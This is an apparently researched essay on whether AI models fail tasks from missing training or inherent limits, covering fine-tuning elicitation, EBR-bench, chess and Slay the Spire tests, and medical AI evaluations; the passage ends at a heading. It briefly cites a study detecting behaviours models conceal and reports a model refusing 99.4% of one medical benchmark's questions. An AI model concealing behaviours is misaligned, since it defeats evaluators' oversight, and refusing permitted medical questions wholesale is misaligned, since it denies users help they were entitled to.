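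### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can help distinguish an ability that a model has but doesn't show from one it lacks, because drawing out an ability usually takes much less training than teaching it. The tester can measure how many training examples the model needs, or how many of its parameters must be adjusted.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) took the second approach. Training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A few dozen adjustments are unlikely to hold a complex new skill, so the models probably had much of it already. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning, where a small add-on with about 0.03%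 as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning recovered 73–90% of its performance. These results agree with *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), which found in controlled experiments that when a model already has a relevant ability, fine-tuning changes it only slightly.

Another measure counts the information that a model takes from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, begin with how surprising each correct answer is to the model. If the model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the answer costs −log₂ *p* bits. A correct answer to which the model gave a 50% chance costs one bit, and one it was certain of costs nothing. The model predicts each answer before training on it, and the measure is:

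excess description length = (total cost of the *n* training answers) − *n* × (average cost of a new answer after training)

An invented example shows how it works. Two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, at one bit per answer, and both finish at 0.1 bits per answer, so their scores before and after training are the same:

- One model already has the ability and works out what the tester wants after five examples. Its total cost is 5 × 1 + 995 × 0.1 = 104.5 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves 4.5 bits.
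- The other model has to learn the subject. Its first 500 answers cost 0.6 bits each on average and the rest cost 0.1, for a total of 350 bits. Subtracting 100 leaves 250 bits.

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. It reports that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out an ability the model already has, and that teaching a new one to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

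Quick learning doesn't always mean that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model may improve early in training just because it learns the format of the answers. A tester can reduce this problem by first teaching the model the format on an unrelated subject. A model may also learn a simple rule from very few examples, even if the rule is completely new to it. For instance, about 30 sentences were enough to repair one of the grammatical gaps that Renduchintala and Bhatia found in a small network.

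Comparing the tested model with another helps identify the cause of a failure. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding behaviours that a model conceals. The method trains a random fraction of the parameters for 100 steps, measures the behaviour every ten steps, and divides each score by the score with all parameters trained. It then repeats this with control models of similar size that researchers believe lack the behaviour. A tester could use the same design for abilities. If the control models learn the task just as quickly, the tested model's quick learning is not evidence that it already knew the task. Zhang and colleagues instead gave their models equal preparation and measured how well each did after training, not how little training it needed.

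### An invented example: adding in base nine

Suppose a tester finds that a model often fails to add twelve-digit numbers in base nine. The set-up is sound, and the model has to answer without tools. The tester also tries short numbers and base ten, and gets these invented scores:

| | Easy: two digits | Hard: twelve digits |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: base ten | 98% | 89% |
| Unfamiliar: base nine | 85% | 37% |

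The model scores 13 points lower in base nine than in base ten on two-column sums, and 52 points lower on twelve-column sums. A modest lack of practice with base nine is enough to explain all four scores in the table, without any special inability to combine new rules with long calculations. If the model gets each column right 99% of the time in base ten and 92% of the time in base nine, with independent errors, it will score 98% in base ten and 85% in base nine on two-column sums, and 89% and 37% on twelve-column sums.

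Other scores would point to a limit. Suppose the model did well on short sums in both base ten and base nine, but scored 37% on long sums in base ten and 35% in base nine. Length would then matter a great deal, and the unfamiliar base hardly at all. The tester should next let the model write out its working. If the scores on long sums recovered, that would mean the model knew how to add but had lacked room to calculate.

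With the original table, the tester could fine-tune the model on 50 short sums in base nine and test it again on new ones. If its score on short sums rises from 85% to 97%, it now gets about 98.5% of columns right, and its score on long sums should rise to about 83%. If that happens, the model already had a method for long addition and needed only a little practice with the new base, so the original failure came from missing data or weak elicitation.

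If the model gets only 40% of long sums right, it has learned short sums in base nine without learning to extend them. It may do well on long sums in base ten only because it has seen a great many of them. This looks like a learning limit, and the tester can measure it by training the model on long sums in base nine. The limit is mild if 200 examples are enough, but a model that needs 100,000 learns this task far less efficiently than a person would. Even failure after 100,000 examples would not prove an architectural limit, since Bai and colleagues' network learned multiplication only after they changed how they trained it.

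### What secret training data conceal

All these comparisons depend on guesses about what a model was trained on. Counts of GitHub projects and master games are reasonable guides to how much public text exists, but developers also generate their own training material. A language with 11 public projects could appear in thousands of artificial exercises. Sharma and Chopra think this unlikely because it would be unprofitable, but they planned to add new secret problems every six months in case developers started training models to do well on their benchmark.

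It is also hard to tell whether a model fails because a task is unfamiliar or because of other features that unfamiliar tasks tend to have. Pleiss and colleagues argue that this problem is unavoidable in chess, since a position far from any human game will almost always have an unusual arrangement of pieces. Separating the two effects would require changing how often such positions appear in pretraining.

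Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer neglected a skill or tried to train it and failed, and this distinction matters most to the dispute between the commercial view and the belief in inherent limits. A developer that never trained its model on base-nine addition and one that trained on a million examples without success could release models with the same score. Fine-tuning can provide some evidence. If 50 examples repair a weakness, the developer probably never tried to fix it. If 10,000 examples don't, the developer may have tried and failed, or the tester may have used poor examples or an unsuitable method. Outsiders can't get this evidence when a company doesn't allow fine-tuning.

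Anyone can search the training data of open models such as Olmo 3, so a tester can count how often each version of a task appears in it and check whether the guesses about familiarity were right. Companies that keep their data secret could still help by publishing the approximate number of pretraining documents and reinforcement-learning tasks for each domain. Outsiders could then see which weak domains had received little training and which had stayed weak despite a lot of it.

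## Obscure games as a test of unprepared ability

Outsiders who can't inspect a company's training data can still choose a task the company had little reason to train for. Epoch AI chose *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, mostly by playing cards. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains the choice. The game is fairly obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. It involves very little spatial reasoning, so weak vision should not decide the result. It also rewards experience. A person takes two to four hours to play the part used in the test and may need dozens of attempts to master the game.

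The test, EBR-bench, measures whether a model improves with practice. The model repeatedly plays a text version of the game's first five days. It has the rulebook, a card database and a map, plus a route-finding tool if it struggles with images. It can complete up to 21 objectives, such as missions and unlocked rewards, but has to discover what they are. In the original version, a model played 10 or 30 times, and only the last 20% of its playthroughs counted, so it could use the others to experiment. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could carry only its notes and whatever the software kept of the earlier conversation from one playthrough to the next.

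### No improvement in 30 playthroughs

In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had not improved over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below 20 objectives, a benchmark based on one experienced player's account of a recent game. Epoch AI guessed that a newcomer would complete 0 to 8 objectives, usually toward the lower end, and that the models did better at first than many newcomers would. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

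The models' worst tactical mistakes involved fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula, in which a 24-card deck also loses one card a round in ordinary play:

rounds in a day ≈ 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
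| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The expert therefore had about twice as many rounds to complete objectives. Good players deal efficiently with hostile creatures and obstacles before pursuing an objective. The models often went straight for the objective and took the damage.

They also made poor use of their practice. A player builds a new deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. The broadest choices alone give 32 types of deck, yet each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried another. Claude Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as GPT-5.2 or the older Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last four practice playthroughs as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted. The flat scores may therefore partly reflect how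 the models chose to practise rather than what they could have learned.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. With it, the models completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives than in the basic ten-playthrough set-up. Epoch AI considered this a modest gain from what was almost an answer key, which suggests that the models had trouble both finding a strategy and carrying it out. But Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, and this raised scores by more, so the models could evidently use more help than the first guide had given them.

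Epoch AI thought it plausible that focused training would improve play, and inferred that "it's likely that AI companies simply haven't prioritized doing so". It took the results as evidence that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". That inference is easy to believe, since there is no commercial demand for a chatbot that plays *Earthborne Rangers*. A lack of training could explain the low scores, but it explains the lack of improvement less well, because people who take up an unfamiliar game haven't trained for it either and normally get better at it. The flat scores look more like the weakness that Dwarkesh Patel described, an inability to learn on the job. A defender of the commercial explanation could answer that keeping useful notes is also a skill that developers had not yet trained their models in.

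### An audit and a change of memory settings

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to check the test, and summarises the findings in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The auditors found no particular flaws in the game tasks, but concluded that as a test of learning the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". They suspected that models could do better than the test showed. Models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy, and left contradictions uncorrected. The auditors wanted the software to make models reorganise their notes regularly, warn them before it shortened their memory, and allow them many more playthroughs.

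Epoch AI accepted that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn, but rejected most of these changes. It wanted to know how models perform "out of the box", and counted organising notes and coping with lost memory among the abilities it was testing. It tried runs of 18 playthroughs, but dropped them because the extra practice was expensive and had little effect. Testing models out of the box is sensible for predicting how they will manage a long project in an ordinary set-up, but it makes a low score poor evidence that a model can't learn the game.

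The memory settings turned out to matter a great deal. The software replaces the record of play with a summary once it reaches a certain length, which happens several times in a single playthrough. In August, Epoch AI compared a threshold of 250,000 tokens with one near each model's maximum, usually about 900,000:

| Model | Score at the lower threshold, compared with the higher one |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.3 percentage points better |
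| Claude Opus 5 | 4.3 points better |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.4 points better |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 points better |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.9 points worse |

The 13.3-point difference equals nearly three objectives, about as much as the first strategy guide had added. Using one setting for every model would have been unfair to either GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5. As on ARC-AGI-3, the choice of what the model could remember changed its score substantially.

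These figures do not overturn the July result, because Epoch AI used the lower threshold in that first version and raised it only at the end of July. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had therefore failed to improve even under the setting that suited them better. Epoch AI had also let models run code and tried two professional coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, without seeing a significant difference. There may have been an undiscovered elicitation gap, but the obvious candidates didn't explain the flat scores.

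### What people scored

The figure of 20 objectives came from one player's recollection, so Epoch AI recruited 15 people between mid-July and mid-August to play under conditions close to the models'. They used a text interface built on the same game engine, had up to ten playthroughs, and knew that only the last two would count. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for a score of 10, labelled "better than AI", and another 25% for a score of 15, labelled "expert performance".

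Two of the 15 participants dropped out early. The best of the others completed all 21 objectives, so every objective is achievable. The participants came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and some already knew the game, so their average score may not match what a random beginner would achieve.

### One overpowered card

Claude and GPT models had little chance of earning the expert bonus that summer. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's work. Stewart (2026) called this "a creative way to break" the benchmark in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

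The card lets a player skip much of what makes the game difficult, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Using it is legal, and the best human participant did so too. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had worked out how to make the most of it. On 22 September, Epoch AI removed the card from the default version of the test because it wanted to measure a range of skills rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, so Epoch AI kept the older models' results on its leaderboard.

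Finding an exceptionally strong move in an unfamiliar game is good play, and it counts against the idea that language models are inherently unable to do so. It is weaker evidence that Astra learned from practice, because a perceptive player might recognise the card's power from its text and the rulebook before playing a round. The jump over earlier models also exaggerates how much broader Astra's skill was, since one discovery made many of the objectives easier at once. Removing the card corrects for that, but it also removes one of the discoveries that a test of learning ought to reward. Epoch AI plans to run new models with and without the card.

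It also added a version in which a model can direct up to four copies of itself, each playing its own game. The researchers had noticed that models kept trying the same strategies, and hoped that several players would try a wider range.

### Learning during the test

A high score can come from a strong start as well as from practice. Since late July, Epoch AI has separated the two by giving each model another run with only two playthroughs and telling it to score as high as possible immediately:

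learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a run of ten − best of the two playthroughs in the short run

If a model's best score is 14 at the end of a long run and 9 in a short one, its learning score is 5. A model that scores 14 in both has a learning score of zero, even though it plays as well as the first model at the end of the long run.

At the time of the audit, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one of Epoch AI's experimental settings, and other leading models had gained two or three. More recently, Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, described Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. (Claude Opus 5.5's earlier gain of five objectives came in only one setting, which may be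 why it doesn't count as the first.)

The comparison with people is approximate. Nobody can erase a person's memory between playthroughs, so Epoch AI measures improvement by subtracting a person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the last two. The participants knew that their early games didn't count, so some may have tried less hard to score in them, which would make their improvement look larger. Epoch AI read their transcripts and found that nobody had wasted those games, but any remaining bias would favour the people.

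These gains make it unlikely that the July failure was due to an architectural limit on learning from notes and summaries, because the models still had nothing else to learn from. A better harness is not a good explanation for the gains either, because Epoch AI had rejected most of the changes that the auditors proposed to help models learn, and it observed that more capable models took better notes. The remaining possibilities are that developers trained models for this kind of long task, or that a more general improvement carried over to it.

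### Better generalisation or new training

OpenAI released Astra about two months after Epoch AI published the benchmark. That was enough time for a company to buy the game, build a digital copy and train a model on it. There is no public evidence that any company did, and companies had little incentive to, since few customers have heard of the test.

The learning score offers some protection against this. A model that had practised *Earthborne Rangers* during training would do better in both the short run and the long one, so its learning score would rise little and might fall. If it started with 18 objectives, it could gain at most three. Training on this particular game therefore would not easily explain the October gains.

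Training on long tasks in general explains them much more easily. A developer could give a model hundreds of other games, or office projects lasting many hours, and reward it for keeping notes that improve its later attempts. That would raise the learning score without exposure to *Earthborne Rangers*. The amount of practice would matter under Chollet's definition of intelligence, though an employer might not care how the model acquired the habit.

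Epoch AI also plots EBR-bench scores against its index of general capability. A model far above the trend plays this game better than its other results predict. It may have been trained on games, or it may have some ability that the index measures poorly, such as managing a long task. The chart can't distinguish between these explanations, but it can identify models worth investigating.

A better test would change some of the game's rules and card effects without publishing the changes. A model that had learned the original game would tend to make moves suited to the old effects, while a model working from the rulebook would adapt. The ban on Astra's favourite card is a small change of this kind, though Epoch AI made it for another reason.

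### Chess and a game without a name

Epoch AI's two puzzle benchmarks guard against preparation in different ways. *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses a familiar game but new positions. A program plays the first six moves for each side at random, then lets Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searches the game for a position with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The program discards positions where the answer is an obvious capture, and produces about one usable puzzle for every five games. The benchmark contains 100 puzzles. Models receive each position as a line of text and may write up to a million tokens before choosing a move.

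When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model scored as high as 40%. Five chess players later tried 20 puzzles each:

| Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | Not reported |
| 2000 (online) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |

Their puzzles were also harder than the full set (the average model scored about 5 percentage points lower on them), so all five players outdid the best model of December 2025. But 20 puzzles are too few for a precise score. A player who could solve 60% of such puzzles would get 15 or more out of 20 right about one time in eight. This imprecision may be why the scores don't follow the ratings closely.

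New positions prevent a model from recalling memorised answers, but it can still be trained on similar puzzles. Chess is an obvious thing to train on, and Epoch AI has published the program that generates the puzzles, so a developer could produce a million more at little cost. A rising score could then reflect this training, as it did for the small language models that researchers have trained on chess.

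Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) has almost the same design, but the game is secret. Epoch AI has disclosed only that it is a puzzle-oriented variant of a well-known game. The organisation again generated 100 positions, each with a single best move, and gives them to models as text. It publishes no prompts, example positions or transcripts, so developers who want to train for the benchmark don't know which game to practise.

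Secrecy helps prevent developers from preparing models specifically for the test, but it has limits. To test a commercial model, Epoch AI normally has to send the positions to the developer's computers, where anyone who read them could probably identify the game. Secrecy also doesn't protect the test from wide training on games. The models may have practised the well-known original, and a developer could train on dozens of board games and happen to include the variant.

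Keeping a game secret also makes mistakes harder to find. Generality Labs audited Chess Puzzles in October 2026 and judged it sound overall, but noticed that several Claude configurations often used up their token allowance without giving a move, which the old version counted as a failure. Epoch AI fixed this by prompting a model to continue when its response is cut short, and asking for an immediate answer if it runs out of tokens. It re-ran every model it could, and scores stayed broadly similar. Outsiders can look for such problems in Chess Puzzles because Epoch AI publishes transcripts, but with a secret game they have to rely on Epoch AI or an auditor it trusts.

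A gap between a model's scores on the two benchmarks could be informative, but not by itself, since the secret puzzles may be harder or easier than the chess puzzles. What matters is how the gap changes from one model to another, as in this invented example:

| Model | Chess Puzzles | Mystery Game Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 35% | 25% |
| New model A | 65% | 27% |
| New model B | 65% | 55% |

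The older model's ten-point gap might reflect only a difference in difficulty. Model A gained 30 points at chess and almost nothing at the secret game, which would suggest training on chess. Model B gained 30 points on both, which would suggest a broader improvement. The broader improvement might have come from better general reasoning or from training on many games, and the table could not show which. With only 100 puzzles in each set, a small change in the gap could also be due to chance.

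### Progress at *Slay the Spire*

Epoch AI introduced SpireClimb in October 2026. Unlike EBR-bench, it uses a popular video game, *Slay the Spire*, in which a player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a series of enemies. A model has to click on the right things on the screen, choose among a huge number of possible plans and play for a long time without help. Chen (2026) reports in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that leading models could barely win only months earlier.

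Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best models won more than 90% of runs at base difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the highest difficulty, where the best human players win an estimated 85% of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, Astra won 17%, and the other models tested won almost none. Because a player has to operate the game on screen, the rapid rise could reflect better computer use, better strategy or both. Companies have commercial reasons to improve computer use, so a model could have become much better at this game even if its developer didn't care about games.

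*Slay the Spire* is nearly ten years old, and models have a lot of knowledge about it. To check how much this knowledge helps, Epoch AI also tested them on *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's highest difficulty, twice its rate in the original. The sequel's highest difficulty is easier, and top players win about 95% of runs there, so Astra's higher win rate doesn't mean it plays the sequel better.

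Odds give a fairer comparison than win rates. A win rate of 85% is odds of about 5.7 to 1, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so the top players' odds improve by a factor of 3.4 in the sequel, while Astra's improve by a factor of 2.6. If the two settings differ in difficulty by the same factor for everyone, Astra lost only a little from playing the less familiar game. Mantell and Stewart similarly conclude that the models' success at the original does not come solely from prior knowledge. However, the human win rates are estimates, and the two games are similar enough that experience of one should help with the other.

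A specialised program has done much better at the original. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a neural network that began with almost no knowledge of the game and learned by playing it. Using one of the game's characters, it won 90 of 100 games at the highest difficulty, examining up to 262,000 positions before each move. Training took 13.8 million games and about a month on the programmer's desktop computer. A person playing eight hours a day, at an hour a game, would need more than 4,700 years to play that many.

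A fairly small system can therefore learn the game, and a leading developer could afford the practice many times over. This makes it plausible that general-purpose models still lose most games at the highest difficulty because developers have neglected the game. But the network learned in a fast simulation built for the purpose and can do nothing else. It also needed far more practice than any person, so its success does not rebut the criticism that AI systems learn inefficiently.

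AI developers may not keep neglecting games. In October 2026, Google showed four Gemini 4 agents finishing *Minecraft* in 27 hours, starting from nothing and without human help. Leong (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*, reports that the agents needed no modifications specific to the game, but this does not establish what the underlying model was trained on. A company that publicises its models' success at games has a reason to train them on games. If companies do so, testers looking for unprepared ability will have to find more obscure games or keep their choices secret.

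## Medicine, where use runs ahead of design

Companies have much more reason to train models for medicine than for *Earthborne Rangers*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported in January that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July the number had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These totals include people who asked about exercise and insurance as well as symptoms. In Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo called health "a core use case of ChatGPT".

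In January OpenAI launched a separate space within ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, so in July OpenAI let the chatbot draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. The company still said that ChatGPT supports doctors' care and does not replace it, and that it uses "dedicated training" to improve the models' answers about health.

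OpenAI has therefore trained its models for medicine but does not offer them for diagnosis. The only basis for calling a diagnostic test unfair is that diagnosis falls outside the product's stated purpose. Anyone who blames a failure on neglect has to explain which part of medicine the company neglected.

### Written questions and scans

Leading models do very well on written medical exams. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 96.6% on MedQA, a standard set of exam questions, and 66.1% on the harder MedXpertQA. Both figures exclude questions the model refused to answer. With refusals included, its MedQA score was 79.7%, and on another of the paper's eight benchmarks it refused 99.4% of the questions. A low medical score can therefore result from a safety restriction rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

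Models did much worse at reading difficult scans. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues collected X-rays, CTs and MRIs from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Two specialists chose 50 hard cases, each with a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave the most specific diagnosis they could, and partly correct answers earned half marks. Testers used the models through their ordinary websites, with reasoning switched on.

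Two months later the same group tested Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro on the same cases, as Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*:

| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, website | 51% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
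| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok 4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The trainees' reported score of 45% is doubtful, because the separate scores Datta and colleagues give for CT (57% on 24 cases), MRI (58% on 13) and X-rays (53% on 13) combine to about 56%. If the separate scores are right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees but did not clearly outperform them. The researchers also deliberately chose unusually hard cases, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a model misreads an ordinary broken wrist.

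A second version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, takes confidence into account. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Someone who is confident in every answer and gets 60% right scores 400 of the 2,000 possible points, but would score 1,200 by answering "I don't know" to the other 40%. Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

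Much of the remaining gap on this test therefore comes from overconfidence, which depends partly on training. A model that is rewarded for correct answers and not penalised for wrong ones learns to guess. Meta had recently changed Muse Spark 1.1 so that it declined to answer more often, and it was the best at recognising which cases to pass to a radiologist. The newest models in this comparison date from the summer of 2026, and several stronger ones have appeared since.

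### Perception, data and demand

*ABRA* (2026) tests reading a scan separately from the rest of a radiologist's work. Its tasks require a model to operate an image viewer and record findings, which the model is given in one version and must identify itself in the other. When given the findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 out of 1 on marking abnormalities and GPT-5.4 scored 0.98. With only the images, they scored 0.02 and 0.03, and Gemini 3 Flash did best with 0.25. The models could evidently use the viewer and fill in the record, so the failure was in reading the images. Models also made mostly visual errors on *Humanity's First Exam*, which is not a medical test.

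Perception may be weak because models have had too few scans to learn from. *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (Peng, 2025) notes that relatively few collections of medical images are diverse and high-quality, and that even fewer include experts' classifications. Medical text is much easier to find. The shortage may also reflect what companies want. The uses OpenAI advertised in January, such as explaining laboratory results and preparing questions for a doctor, mostly involve text and numbers, so a company could care a lot about health and still do little about scans.

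An architectural limit is the least likely explanation. Google's score on the original 50 cases rose from 29% to 57% between August and November 2025, though outsiders don't know whether it added medical images to the training data.

Evidence is mixed on whether training a model on many scans improves results, as it should if scarce data is the problem. Harrison.ai, which sells such a model, states in its press release, *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5* (2026), that no other AI model it evaluated could pass a part of the British radiology exam that its own model passed. But in the company's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, did best on most of the automatic measures that compare a draft report with a reference. Harrison.ai argues that these measures penalise its model for writing longer and more specific reports, which is possible,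 but the company is judging its own product. On the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, medical training alone did not make up for whatever else the models trained for medicine lacked. They did worse than the leading general-purpose models because they attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

High scores on image questions also need checking. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) warns that a model can answer some X-ray questions without using the X-ray. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with work by human experts, wrote 200 new questions in the style of a public test that combines medical images with patient details. Five models that had scored between 74% and 84% on the public test scored between 61% and 65% on the new questions. The new questions may be harder, but a uniform rise in difficulty would not explain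 why Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 21 points and GPT-5.4 lost 12. Familiarity with the public test might explain the difference, although with 200 questions some of it could be chance.

### Scores after companies began training for health

OpenAI's main health benchmark, HealthBench, consists of 5,000 conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and chatbots (*MDIA*, 2026).

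Scores have risen since OpenAI began using these tests. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model released in May, scored substantially better on a set of health tests than the free model from March. The company also had physicians answer typical health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing these answers with the models', and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's higher. In real ChatGPT health conversations, the share of answers that automatic monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months.

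OpenAI ran all of these evaluations itself, and its test criteria come from the same network of physicians whose feedback guides its model development. A model trained toward these physicians' idea of a good answer would score well even if it had never seen a test question. OpenAI's models were also getting better at general reasoning during this period. To measure the effect of the health training, the company would have to compare the same model with and without that training.

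*InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of 22 models, offers indirect evidence that companies' priorities matter. Among the ten models it ranked highest overall, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came first and second on HealthBench Professional in all six medical specialties it names. On 75 tasks in American healthcare administration, such as seeking an insurer's approval for treatment, they completed only 16.0% and 14.2%, while GLM-5.3, which ranked 13th overall, completed 24.0%. OpenAI's models did best on the kind of conversation the company had chosen to measure. But the administrative tasks also require long work with software, so the harness may have contributed to the low scores.

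The scores within HealthBench Professional are harder to explain by how easily each skill can be trained. The ten leading models had a median score of 69.1 for communicating with patients and 47.0 for medical calculation. Calculation should be easier to train, because a computer can check a calculation much more easily than it can judge bedside manner. The grading criteria for calculations may have been stricter.

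InclusionMed dropped the original HealthBench because it no longer separated leading models well. It also rejected three tests of medical knowledge on which scores had approached the maximum.

### General-purpose models and clinical tools

A hospital can choose software by asking whether tools built for medicine work better than general-purpose ones, without settling why models fail. Published comparisons have produced conflicting results. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had American physicians compare answers without knowing which system wrote them. The questions came from users of OpenEvidence, a search and advice tool for clinicians. The paper's results contrast with those of an earlier study, which took its questions from an organisation's own version of ChatGPT and found that general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence and other specialised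 tools on several clinical qualities.

Each set of questions may have favoured the product it came from, because people learn what a tool is good at and ask it those kinds of questions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also cites a published objection that limited benchmarks restrict what can be concluded from such a comparison. The choice of judge matters too, since when general-purpose models graded the answers in the OpenEvidence comparison, their rankings often differed from the physicians' and the models were systematically overconfident.

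A specialised tool does not have to contain a specially trained model. MDIA, for example, is a diagnostic system built around a general-purpose model without fine-tuning. If such a system beats the same model in a plain chat window, it has closed an elicitation gap, but its success does not show whether the model needed more medical training.

General-purpose models have also caught up with symptom checkers, which ask a fixed series of questions and suggest where to seek care. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, a 2023 study of 37 emergency patients, found that the symptom checker Ada gave unsafe advice in 14% of cases, compared with 41% for ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 and 22% on GPT-4. In a later British test, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the National Health Service's online checker missed one.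 Five cases are far too few to show that the chatbots are safer.

### A capable model and a confused patient

None of these tests includes a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having one of ten medical problems. Participants had to list the conditions they might have and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a web search or their own knowledge.

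When the researchers gave the written scenarios straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models did much worse:

| Who named at least one relevant condition | Share |
|---|---|
| Model, given the whole scenario | 91–99% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
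| Participant, after the conversation | Under 34.5% |

The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high, and about equally well at choosing what to do.

People missed the right answer partly because many of them told the model too little. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important symptoms. The models also suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which only about a third were relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Small differences in wording could change the advice greatly. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

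Most of this failure has little to do with missing medical knowledge, because the result also depends on the person using the model. A developer can still improve the result by training the model to ask better questions and give one clear recommendation, and OpenAI says its newer models are better at asking for context. The models in the experiment are old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the researchers' warning about testing does not depend on its size. Bean and colleagues found that a model's scores on matching MedQA questions barely predicted how well people did with it. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real participants and only weakly predicted their results.

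### Who needs the emergency department

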